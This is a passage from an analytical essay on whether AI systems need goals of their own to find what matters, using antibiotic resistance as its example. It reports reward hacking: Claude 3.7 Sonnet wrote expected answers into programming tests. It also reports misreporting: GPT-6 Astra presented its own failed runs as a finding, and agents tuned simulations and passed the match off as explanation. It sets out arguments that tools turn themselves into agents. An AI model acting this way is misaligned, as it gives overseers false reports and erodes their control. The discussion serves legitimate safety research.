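| Hospitals keep new antibiotics in reserve | The drugs will still work in the worst cases | Sales may not cover the cost of the trials |
| Many patients' records wrongly list a penicillin allergy | Staff should check before using a stronger drug | Left out |
| Farms buy antibiotics in bulk | Left out | Farms could be a second market |

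The network is the same in both cases, and everything it writes may be true. The outputs differ because the two openings imply different purposes. Only the strategist mentions farms, as customers, but that is enough to give an alert official the lead that the pharmacist missed. The official could also ask for notes from a vet, a water engineer and a farmer. Choosing those roles still means deciding what is relevant, but it is easier than listing the possible causes of resistance, because the ministry already knows which professions exist.

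There is good evidence that an assigned role changes what a model writes. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) used 145,090 posts and comments by language-model agents with assigned personas. A classifier choosing among 43 personas picked the right one 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. This shows that the roles produce different writing, but not that a simulated pharmacist notices what a real one would.

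### The assistant as a character

Most officials will only ever use a commercial assistant, not a raw predictor. Marks and colleagues describe that assistant as a character too. Training on human text teaches the network to simulate many people, and later training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant.

Several findings fit this account. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal patterns associated with character traits appeared within the first 0.22% of one model's initial training, and that researchers could still use them to steer the model's behaviour after it had become an assistant. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models further on stories about human characters, and some of the characters' traits carried over to the assistant. Marks and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Lu and colleagues that models represent the Assistant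 much as they represent helpful human professionals. A ministry that asks an assistant about resistance may therefore get something like a consultant's sense of what matters, adjusted to the preferences of the company that trained it.

### Borrowing a sense of what is interesting

Some researchers use a model's imitation of human interests to direct another system's learning. An agent in a game world can practise endless tasks, most of them pointless. Researchers often favour tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, but an agent can also make steady progress on pointless tasks, such as rearranging the silverware in slightly new ways. Rewarding novelty with a formula does no better, because agents find trivial ways to score well. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) instead asked a language model which tasks people would find interesting, reasoning that people naturally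 write about what interests or bores them.

Their main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that were too hard to learn. The method first weights each task by the agent's recent progress and then multiplies the weight of any task the language model calls boring by 0.001. If the agent were progressing equally on all 105 learnable tasks, the share of practice spent on interesting ones would rise from

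15 / 105 = 14%

to

15 / (15 + 90 × 0.001) = 99%.

After 100 million steps, the agent had learned 82 tasks, meaning it succeeded at each at least a fifth of the time. It learned 55 when the researchers picked tasks by progress alone and 4 when they picked at random. It learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 using progress alone and 3 using random picks.

The result is impressive, but the researchers had decided beforehand that repetition was boring, a judgement that is easy to agree with. It is far easier to see that collecting five pieces of wood is much like collecting four than to see that pig feed is worth surveying.

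*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) gives the language model a larger role. The model proposes a task for a simulated robot and writes the code for both the environment and the reward. A second check compares the task with similar ones in an archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. The robot then trains on the task, and the result goes into the archive to inform later proposals. The system thus repeatedly makes a version of the first relevance decision, which question to ask, without a person.

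This arrangement still has a goal, which people assigned. Zhang and colleagues tell the language model in its prompt that the agent's ultimate goal is to learn "as many interestingly different skills as possible". The surrounding code repeats that aim for as long as the program runs, much as a standing coordinator would. OMNI is therefore good evidence that a sense of what is interesting can come from imitation, but not that an open-ended system can do without a goal.

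### Whether a simulated search is a real one

One side of the dispute holds that the goals belong to the character. Shanahan and colleagues write that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. When the strategist's memo ends, no goal of selling antibiotics remains in the network, and the next prompt could have it write for a rival company.

The other side holds that a model simulating a search for a good plan is actually searching for one. To predict a chess champion's move in a position nobody has reached before, a model has to find a strong move, and that move is just as strong if somebody plays it. Shanahan and colleagues concede much of this. They say that once a role-playing system can send emails or spend money, the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". A simulated fraudster can still cause someone to lose real money.

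A model can write some of the strategist's memo from familiar phrases, but wherever the company's situation is new, to continue it well the model has to select steps by how well they would serve the company. The second side is right that this is goal-directed search, and the first side is right that the target can come from the prompt and end with it, like an assigned goal. But the official may not realise what goal they have assigned. A request for a strategist's memo implies an aim of winning over the board, and the model may choose and arrange its facts to that end.

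An assistant's goals may not vanish with the prompt. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) contrasts the fleeting characters of the simulator view with the Assistant, a persona that later training favours over the rest. Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text outside its own turns. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and, depending on the result, set either a harmless probability problem or a task about poisoning a city's water. A neutral predictor would give heads and tails equal odds. The model gave an 88% chance to the result that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other. Across 50 versions of the message, it favoured results that led to the tasks it preferred, while the same model before assistant training stayed near 50%.

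Marks and colleagues think this counts against the view that assistants are still pure predictors, but they don't think it shows where the preference is. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may be affecting text by other characters. They also describe a possible simple mechanism that switches between personas to keep users engaged, although no persona has that aim. The Assistant's stated reasons would not reveal such a goal.

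### Where nobody has judged yet

An accurate imitator also copies what people neglect. Suppose 95 out of 100 past ministry reports on resistance discuss only hospitals. A model continuing a new report may also leave out farms, even if they are the most likely source according to the studies in its training data. Asking for a vet's report would probably fix that. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model has no access to information that its data collection could not have picked up, and no choice of role changes this. If the official asks for next year's research notes, the model can make up plausible swab results for pigs that nobody has swabbed.

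A predictor can still do more than repeat old opinions. janus argues that a model learns general patterns and can apply them to situations no text describes. A model that has learned from microbiologists to follow up unexplained cases could well do the same with a strain that appeared last week. Most new problems resemble old ones closely enough for this to be useful. Imitation is weakest when progress depends on pursuing something almost everyone thought unimportant. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and a model trained on their papers would seldom have suggested looking for bacteria.

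LawZero avoids imitation, which Bengio and colleagues think could pass on human drives such as self-preservation. The Predictor would still learn a great deal about what people find important from its contextualized data. If thousands of vets have written about animal feed, the Predictor could estimate how likely an experienced vet is to investigate the farms.

LawZero gives up an imitator's ability to continue the notes unprompted. The Predictor can't rate "a vet would check the feed" until a person or another component supplies that statement, whereas an imitator might write it even if nobody had thought of feed. LawZero may also restrict the questions that would help most. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should refuse questions about how agents would behave, so that nobody can ask what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. As worded, that rule would also stop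 an official from asking what an experienced vet would check first.

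## The case that finding what matters takes a goal-directed agent

An experienced vet has two advantages over the systems described so far. She can act on a hunch, swabbing one barn and using the result to choose the next, and she cares whether the animals live. Critics of goal-free AI base a different objection on each advantage. Some argue from engineering that a system free to act will learn more, and be more valuable, than one that only answers. Others argue that nothing can be relevant to a system with nothing at stake, however well it performs. People often confuse these objections because both are put in terms of "agents", but experiments could settle the dispute about performance without settling the one about stakes.

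### What agents gain by acting

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern, makes the engineering case at length. The case rests on two separate premises: customers will prefer agents, and agents will be more intelligent.

The economic premise starts from Amdahl's law. If people account for a fraction f of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/f times faster. In Gwern's example, a trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay can never run more than twice as fast. The pressure to remove people grows as software improves. If planning a round of hospital tests takes the software nine days and an official one day, the official accounts for a tenth of the wait. Once the software needs only nine minutes, the official accounts for more than 99% of it.

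People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

This premise, about what companies are likely to build, looks right so far. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) cites a survey of 1,000 developers of business AI in which 99% were exploring or developing agents, although exploring them requires little commitment. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the change. Amdahl's law also gives less reason to remove human approval when the slow step is outside anyone's control. If a trial of a ban on farm antibiotics takes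 a year, an official who spends a day approving it adds less than 0.3% to the total time.

The premise about intelligence would matter even to a ministry in no hurry. Some data are more informative than others, so a system that can choose its own data will learn faster than one that takes what it is given. A laboratory looking for the lowest dose of colistin that stops a strain growing could test a thousand random doses. It could reach similar precision in about ten tests by starting with the middle dose and halving the remaining range each time.

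Gwern finds useful choices of this kind at every level of a neural network. Attention mechanisms select which words in a sentence get most of the computation. Other methods determine how long to work on a problem, which examples to train on, or how to design the next network. At the outermost level, a system acts on its surroundings and learns from what happens. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it try positions that weren't in the records. Chai and Railton argue more generally that every action based on an expectation is also an experiment, because the result can show that the expectation was wrong.

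Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time for exploring to be worthwhile. Gwern also admits that agents are harder to build, that training them can take much more computation, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

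This is a strong argument about efficiency, but it doesn't show that the gains come from an outcome goal. Nearly every language model uses attention mechanisms, including those that only predict text, and the laboratory that halves its range of doses needs no goal beyond finding the dose. Most of what Gwern calls agency is goal-directed search for a more accurate answer, which LawZero's design also allows. AlphaGo's self-play is a clearer case of an outcome goal, since the program earned its reward by winning.

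### Plans that put the planner in charge

A tool that is not an agent might still recommend creating one. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best plan within the user's money, energy and influence. The tool is one of the user's resources, and perhaps the most powerful, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. A ministry that asked for the cheapest way to halve drug-resistant infections might receive a plan in which the planning software orders the tests, moves the patients and licenses the farm drugs.

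A less explicit plan could have officials consult the software every morning and follow its advice, which Armstrong counts as an indirect way of making it an agent. Gwern makes a related point about Google Maps, which guides so many drivers that its directions change the traffic.

One commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and stop would not create an agent, because the agent would not stop. Armstrong answered that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop does not limit what the plan contains. He was confident he could construct a toy case in which the tool's top plan was to become an agent, but said the real question was how far it would generalise.

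Armstrong's argument is about which plan is most efficient, and officials can reject that plan. If the plan that hands over control would cost $40 million and the best plan that keeps people in charge would cost $55 million, the ministry can keep control by paying the extra $15 million. It would be harder to write a constraint that rules out disguised versions of the first plan, such as the morning consultation. Armstrong also writes that the tool would be "motivated" to become an agent, which goes further than his argument. A program that ranks plans by cost would put the plan that hands over control first even if it had no preference about whether anyone adopted it.

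### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares links agency to the length of a task in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). A long project runs into unforeseen obstacles, and a system that switches to a new target at each one will not finish. Soares says that a system "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, and he makes no claim about feelings. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense because it reaches checkmate however its opponent plays.

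Soares thinks it is almost tautological that a system good at long tasks will want things. He adds, with less argument, that it may not want what its developers intended. People, for example, invented birth control even though evolution selected them for leaving descendants.

An oracle can't avoid the problem by writing out the whole plan in advance. Ten experiments in a row, each with four possible results, can produce 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of results, and the oracle would have to work out what each sequence meant. So somebody has to report every result as it arrives and ask for the next step. Soares thinks calling such a system an oracle provides only false comfort.

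In the discussion of Soares's post, Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, replied that a system may be good at finding the action that maximises X without wanting X. One can test this by asking the same system about Y. If it plans for Y just as skilfully, its user can control the target by changing the prompt. Arguments that AI will resist its users depend on the users not having that control, and Christiano thought that Soares's case was persuasive mainly because it switched between two meanings of "want". One of Soares's defenders agreed that a system that wanted whatever its prompt specified would be very safe, but said it would still want things.

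Another commenter described how developers might train a system for a six-month project without rewarding the final result. A reviewer would rate each hour of the system's work by how well it seemed to serve the project, giving about 1,000 ratings at 40 hours a week. The system might learn to aim for the reviewer's approval, which is also a goal, but a much shorter-term one. It might also do the job less well than a system trained on final results, though the commenter left open how much less.

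Soares is right about the system as a whole, but this tells us little about the model inside it. A standing coordinator that returns to resistant infections after every setback wants fewer of them in Soares's sense, even if that want is recorded only in a file of notes. How likely the model itself is to acquire a lasting aim depends on its training. When Soares wrote, language models were poor at long tasks and seemed to want very little, and he considered these nearly the same fact. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Users state the target of such tasks in the prompt, so this success doesn't show that the models keep any aim afterwards.

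### Persistence without a lasting aim

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) explains why a system that persists within a task needn't persist beyond it. Evolution selected whole organisms that survived, so every animal's abilities developed to help it stay alive. Training selects network settings that do well on tasks, and the network's own survival isn't part of the score. Drexler points out that training a program to win a game doesn't train it to want to play, even though it may learn to get around every defence. Knowledge can also last without a lasting self, since many copies of a system can share what each has learned.

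Drexler thinks lasting aims could come from reinforcement learning, imitation of people, designs that store goals, or economic competition. Yudkowsky and Soares consider them much more likely than he does. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. It cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers, although neither its users nor its developer, Anthropic, wanted this. This is good evidence that a trained model can pursue a target nobody assigned. But the cheating served the task at hand, so it's weak evidence of an aim that continues after the task is over.

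Competition doesn't show that finding what matters requires an agent. Drug companies might replace advisory systems with agents because agents get products to market sooner and are therefore more profitable, even though the research may not have required them. A health ministry isn't racing a rival to treat the same patients, so it could keep a slower system if the results were good enough. To show that agents are necessary, critics would need a task at which tools fail no matter how much time and help people give them.

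### Having something at stake

Some philosophers think a goal-free system can't understand why anything matters. John Haugeland objected that computers don't give a damn. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* explains his view that some of what people say makes sense only to a being that can feel guilt, shame or embarrassment. Someone translating an embarrassing story has to understand why it is embarrassing. Similarly, if a hospital writes three months late that it is "still checking" its infection figures, an official who knows what embarrassment feels like will suspect that the figures are bad.

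This has held up poorly as a prediction about performance, since a raw text predictor could write the story of the lukewarm job reference. What such a model understands is less clear. It learned about rivalry from the writing of people who had felt it, and Haugeland could say that it relies on their concern rather than having any of its own.

Hubert Dreyfus made a broader objection, drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger. According to Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008), Dreyfus traced the frame problem partly to the assumption that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour. A vet who walks into a barn notices the coughing pig because years of looking after pigs have shaped what stands out to her. She doesn't list facts and cross out the irrelevant ones. In *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, Dreyfus raised the possibility that detached reasoning derives from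 this kind of involvement and continues to depend on it.

According to Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*, he thought that putting a frame around a situation turns it into an artificial world. That is useful for playing chess or evaluating a complex system, but he held that no "frame of all frames" would let a robot respond to every situation, and that more knowledge or computing power won't supply one. Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the Predictive Mind*, applies the argument to theories that treat the mind itself as a predictor, and finds some of the difficulties more acute there.

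In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) extend the objection from people to all living things. They start from the idea that something is relevant to a being only if it helps or hinders what that being wants. In their account, wanting begins with the need to stay alive. A bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself from what it takes in, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad. It swims towards sugar and away from poison without any awareness. A machine, they argue, has only the purposes that people impose on it.

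They then argue that no algorithm can fully do what the bacterium does. An algorithm searches a space of possibilities that somebody has defined. Choosing that space is another search, which needs a space of its own, and so on without end. Nobody can list every feature that might be relevant, because relevant features have no property in common. They conclude that relevance realization, their term for turning ill-defined problems into well-defined ones, is "not completely formalizable".

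Jaeger and colleagues apply the same objection to computational theories of attention. In one, strategies compete for a thinker's limited resources. In another, the mind gives more weight to information that reduces its prediction errors. They accept that both theories are useful but say that each assumes a thinker who already has goals, without explaining where those goals came from.

The regress is a real problem, but organisms would face it too if they didn't inherit responses from ancestors that survived, and human text could give a network similar starting points. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the purposes in the text belong to people, and that a machine loses nothing if it is wrong. That may be true, but the ministry is asking what is relevant to its patients, not to the machine. Jaeger and colleagues also compare relevance to mathematics, where Gödel showed that any formal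 system that is complicated enough leaves some truths unproved. This is only an analogy, and limits on proof wouldn't stop a program from suggesting the farms. They accept that algorithms can mimic relevance realization, though never capture all of it.

### Finding what matters to someone else

Defenders of AI can accept much of this and still build useful machines. In *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1986), John McCarthy wrote that the field's theory was that computation could produce intelligent behaviour. The field did not have to claim that intelligence was computation.

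Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026), in *Realize What Matters*, go further and use relevance realization to guide the design of R3Con, a system that answers questions about collections of documents too large for a language model to read at once. The model first summarises what each document contributes to the question. It then rereads every document from scratch alongside the summaries of the others, so that a detail can become relevant because of something in a different document. Finally, it designs a structure to suit the question, such as a table, fills it in from the documents, and works out an answer.

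The researchers tried this on *Dracula*, a novel told through letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings, by asking whom Dracula kills. One cutting reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's helm, a detail that matters only in light of the captain's log, in which he plans to tie his hands to the wheel. R3Con identified all 13 victims, which nine rival systems failed to do. It also beat the strongest rival by about 20 percentage points on one benchmark of questions about large document collections and by 8 on another.

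R3Con had no stake in the answer, yet it revised its assessment of what was relevant as it read. It might find the farms in the ministry's files in the same way, by connecting patients' addresses in one report with antibiotic sales in another. But the researchers supplied the question and the documents. Their results are strong evidence that a machine can find what matters for a given task, which Jaeger and colleagues had partly conceded, but they are little evidence of whether it can decide which task is worth doing.

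### Five points in dispute

Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, whereas living agents revise their goals as well as their plans. An open-ended problem calls for that kind of revision, as when the ministry stops asking about prescriptions and starts asking about farms. Neither the engineering argument nor the argument about stakes establishes that the machine has to make the change. Whether a goal-free design can cope depends on five questions:

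1. Can people go on choosing the questions when AI systems work much faster and know much more than they do?
2. Does deciding what to investigate next require a preference about how the world turns out, or only a question to answer?
3. Does dividing limited computing time among lines of thought imply a utility function, and if so, what does it value?
4. Can markets and scientific communities find what matters without a goal that their members share?
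5. Does training on outcomes turn a predictor into a goal-directed searcher whose aims outlast its tasks?

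## Can choosing the question be left to people?

Oracles, bounded services and LawZero's Predictor all depend on a client who knows what to ask. Leaving that to people matters little if choosing the question is a small part of the work, but research from the 1970s suggests that it is often the larger part.

### Problems that arrive without a question

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, described in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) what a problem needs before a machine can work on it in the ordinary way. It needs a definite test for a solution and a "problem space" that can represent the starting point, the goal, every state in between and the legal moves between them. Applying the test and making the moves must also take only a practical amount of computing. A sliding-tile puzzle meets all these requirements. "What should we do about antibiotic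 resistance?" fails the first, because officials haven't agreed on what would count as a solution.

Simon's main example was an architect designing a house. The client's wishes and budget settle very little at first. The architect sketches an overall plan, remembers that the house needs heating, treats that as a small and fairly definite problem, and finds that the answer changes the plan. Each piece has a clear structure while the architect is working on it, but the whole does not. Simon thought that much of the effort of problem solving goes into giving problems a structure, and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. He argued that an ordinary problem-solving program could do all this if it also had a large memory that kept bringing up new considerations.

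Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, were less hopeful. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) they described "wicked problems", which have no definitive formulation, no natural stopping point and no complete list of possible solutions. They wrote that "the formulation of a wicked problem is the problem!" and gave poverty as an example. A planner who thinks that poor people lack skills will look at schools, while a planner who blames the regional economy will look at employers. Each explanation points to a remedy, so the planner can't collect the relevant information first and think about remedies later.

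The same goes for the health ministry. An official who blames doctors' habits will collect prescribing records, and only someone who already sees farms as a place to act will count pigs. The official therefore can't write the question and hand over the rest, because writing it requires knowing part of the answer. Belkin's library users had a similar problem, since they couldn't specify what would fill the gaps in their knowledge. Rittel and Webber argued from experience of social planning and offered no measurements. A wicked problem may also contain many ordinary ones, such as whether strain K occurs in pigs, which is a definite question once somebody asks it.

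Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi tried to measure problem finding, the work of deciding which problem to solve. For *The Creative Vision* (1976), they studied 31 male students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. Each student came into a studio with two tables, one empty and one holding 27 objects, including a velvet hat, a brass horn and a glass prism. The researchers asked him to arrange some of the objects on the empty table and draw them. They recorded how many objects he handled, how closely he examined them, how unusual his choices were and how late the drawing took its final form. Some students picked up a few objects and started drawing, while others tried out many and kept changing their minds.

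Artists and critics then rated the drawings. Students who had explored more tended to get higher marks for originality, but the link with technical skill was much weaker. About seven years later, the researchers asked people in the art world how the students' careers had gone. Those who had explored more had generally been more successful, though the relationship was modest.

The study is clever but small, and all the students were men at a single school. Success as an artist also depends on money, dealers and stubbornness, and many of the students had left art by then. A student who handles twenty objects might be good at finding problems, or might just care more about drawing, which would also keep him in the profession. The result is a reason to suspect that effort spent before the problem is settled helps, but it can't establish that this is true for epidemiologists.

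### Agents with a puzzle and no question

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, puts seven AI agents in a situation similar to that studio by giving them 26 partly solved problems from six sciences. Each problem starts with an observation that challenged experts' understanding. In one, two models of heat transport predict that the plasma in a planned fusion reactor will hold energy equally well, but their predictions of the reactor's power output differ by a factor of two. The agent gets a simulator, one powerful graphics chip, four hours and up to 1,000 steps. It decides what to simulate, then submits an explanation, a program that makes predictions from the explanation, and a laboratory log.

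The benchmark scores the program by how well it predicts data the agent hasn't seen. It scores the explanation with 306 yes-or-no questions that the researchers developed with scientists in each field. For a problem about Antarctic ice shelves, the questions cover topics such as why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched. Two AI judges, which can run further simulations, decide whether the insight behind each question follows from the agent's explanation, and whether the explanation contradicts basic assumptions of the field. The agents don't see the questions, but they are instructed to look for insights and told that another scientist will assess what they find.

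| | Predictive accuracy | Insight | Problems on which the explanation broke a basic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The best agents predicted almost as well as the scientists' own models but explained much less. An agent's accuracy was also a poor guide to how well it explained. When Geng and colleagues compared two agents on the same problem, the more accurate one had the lower insight score about 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if accuracy and insight were unrelated. In astrophysics, five agents had average accuracies between 67.1% and 69.8%, but their insight scores ranged from 33.6% to 63.4%.

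This is a reason to doubt that an accuracy objective will also produce a sense of relevance. Two systems can forecast the same measurements equally well, even if one has an explanation that suggests much more to investigate. LawZero's Predictor might do better than these agents, since its prior favours short theories and its Explainer has to state them. But none of the seven agents works that way, so the benchmark doesn't test this.

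Experts who read the logs found that agents often based all their later work on an early choice they never justified, such as which neurons to treat as the output of a worm's navigation circuit. Agents also adjusted a simulation until it matched the target, then presented the match as an explanation. Fable 5.1 identified a numerical setting as a possible cause of part of its fusion result, but didn't change the setting to check. GPT-6 Astra identified how the plasma responded to differences in temperature and density, but didn't explore whether a different kind of turbulence might improve the reactor.

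In one worm problem, GPT-6 Astra did not claim a result. It reported that it had established no mechanism, that the task didn't define which cells or signals to explain, and that it had asked for clarification, which nobody was there to give. The experts counted this as a failure, and it is one for a scientist working alone, but it would have been rather good behaviour for an oracle whose user knew how to answer.

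### What happened when the agent got the questions

Geng and colleagues also tried giving Fable 5.1 more guidance on two of the problems, one about a worm's nervous system and one about the fusion reactor. In the first version they switched on a "goal" feature, with text saying that a good mechanism should be accurate, apply beyond the original data and perhaps open up new research. In the second they put the insight questions themselves in the instructions. The figures show how many percentage points each change added to the part of the overall score that comes from insight:

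| | Worm's nervous system | Fusion reactor |
|---|---|---|
| General goal | +10.0 | +7.9 |
| The insight questions | +32.5 | +15.8 |

A stated goal helped, and the questions helped two to three times as much. The agent evidently had considerable ability that it didn't use until someone told it what to explain. Geng and colleagues point out that this setting is unnatural, because scientists facing a new puzzle don't yet know which insights its explanation will yield.

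Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Across the whole benchmark, Fable 5.1's explanations supported 42.4% of the insights when judges could work out the consequences themselves. The score fell to 22.7% when judges counted only insights that the agent had stated and tested. The stricter rule explains some of the drop, but much of the rest comes from insights that followed from Fable 5.1's own explanations but that it hadn't identified or hadn't judged worth testing.

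The gap between agents and people is less certain than it looks in the table. The questions are based partly on what human scientists had already found, which favors those scientists, and an agent gets no credit for an insight that isn't on the list. The agents also had four hours, while the scientists had taken as long as they needed. However, experts said the AI judges were sometimes too generous, which may make the gap look smaller than it is. One expert compared Fable 5.1's fusion work to a master's student's. The guidance experiment avoids the bias in the questions because it compares an agent with itself on the same list, but it covers only one agent and two problems.

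### Telling a good line of work from a bad one

Choosing between two proposals should be easier than thinking of one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, many of them from prompts it had reverse-engineered from human-written proposals. Experienced researchers scored Claude's proposals out of five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

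Even the researchers found this hard. Baig and colleagues estimate that the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time before discussion, and 68% afterwards on the judgements they felt strongly about. For the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, estimated agreement was 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of those pairs. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score 50%, give or take about five points by chance, so 60% isn't far above guessing.

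Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different prompts. That implies it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that this happens because models give too much weight to how well each proposal answers the prompt when both answer the same one. They favour the proposal that follows the prompt more closely over the one that might matter more, just as the search engine scores best by ranking the farm study last.

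The problem seems to persist in newer models. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two other recent models scored near chance. A commenter on the *TASTE* post at the forum LessWrong reasonably objected that the original test was unfair to both people and Fable 5, since people had about ten minutes for each proposal and Fable 5 thought only briefly, without searching the web.

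*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI graded models on its own employees' work. In October, the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an answer-length limit so low that 22% of its runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

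The November round included newer models, and Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem if the same model is to propose the questions and choose among them.

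It is unclear which part of research the models are worst at. Hong and colleagues found them good at suggesting promising directions but weak at turning those into experiments somebody could run. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models read the literature up to 2025, then compared the more than 90,000 resulting proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched people in broad direction but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

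The pattern is reversed in political science. For *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had graders compare proposals by 19 models with condensed versions of papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. Graders found the research designs from almost every leading model since January 2026 more convincing than Snyder's, but they still thought most of these models' research questions were less valuable than his. However, the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were valuable, and Hall and Myers wonder whether there is any standard of value for an AI system to aim at.

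A model can easily pick up a broad direction such as "look into farm antibiotics" from what people have already written, so suggesting one may not show much judgement. These tests also all use people's opinions as the standard, either as grades or as decisions about what to publish, so a model would lose marks for a proposal that was better than its graders could appreciate. For example, a 1975 proposal to look for bacteria in stomach ulcers would probably have done badly on any of these tests.

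### Problems that people had already posed

AI's achievements in mathematics may seem to conflict with this. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*. Every square matrix of complex numbers with two or more rows maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions. Their question was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. Claude built an operator that has no such subspace.

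People had done a lot to prepare that question. In 1954, Nachman Aronszajn and Kennan Smith proved that the answer is yes for compact operators, a well-behaved class. Per Enflo later built a counterexample in a more general kind of space. Results like these made the Hilbert space case stand out as the one worth settling. By the time Claude worked on it, the question was exactly stated and well known, and the standard for a correct answer was definite enough that a computer could check a formal version of the proof.

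People also posed the two optimisation problems that OpenAI's systems solved in November, which Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. One of them derives from a conjecture that Warren Hirsch made in 1957. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives two more examples, both open problems in black hole physics that physicists had posed.

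AI systems can solve less famous questions just as easily if somebody states them well. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, cites a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of them, for less than $3 each.

The machine made some of the decisions about relevance in these cases. To find its counterexample, Claude had to choose which constructions to try, which known results might help and when to give up on an approach, so it made three of the four relevance decisions very well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) likewise found that the best model now beats human experts at choosing experiments for a fixed problem, but they didn't test how well it chooses the problem. The evidence for AI systems is weakest on that decision, which oracle designs leave to people.

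### What agents' failures say about goals

These failures give neither side much support, because the systems that did badly on EurekaBench had goals. Their makers had trained them with rewards for completing tasks, and the benchmark gave each one an aim, which it pursued by searching. Their poor results show that having a task goal is not enough for a system to work out what matters.

That doesn't make goals unnecessary, since they may be necessary but not sufficient. A system with no goals might have scored even lower, but nobody has given one the same test. Jaeger and colleagues could say that the agents failed because nothing was at stake for them. An engineer could say that their training had rewarded the wrong things, which is closer to what Geng and colleagues think. They propose rewarding agents for testing their explanations and backing their insights with experiments. If that worked,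 it would be some evidence that better goals lead to better questions, at least where experts have already agreed on what a good insight looks like.

The guidance experiment is the most encouraging result for goal-free designs, because it suggests that people who supply good questions can get far more out of a system without giving it wider goals. It is also the most awkward result, because the people in that experiment already knew the field and had worked out the questions in advance, which the ministry hasn't done.

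### When people are the slow part

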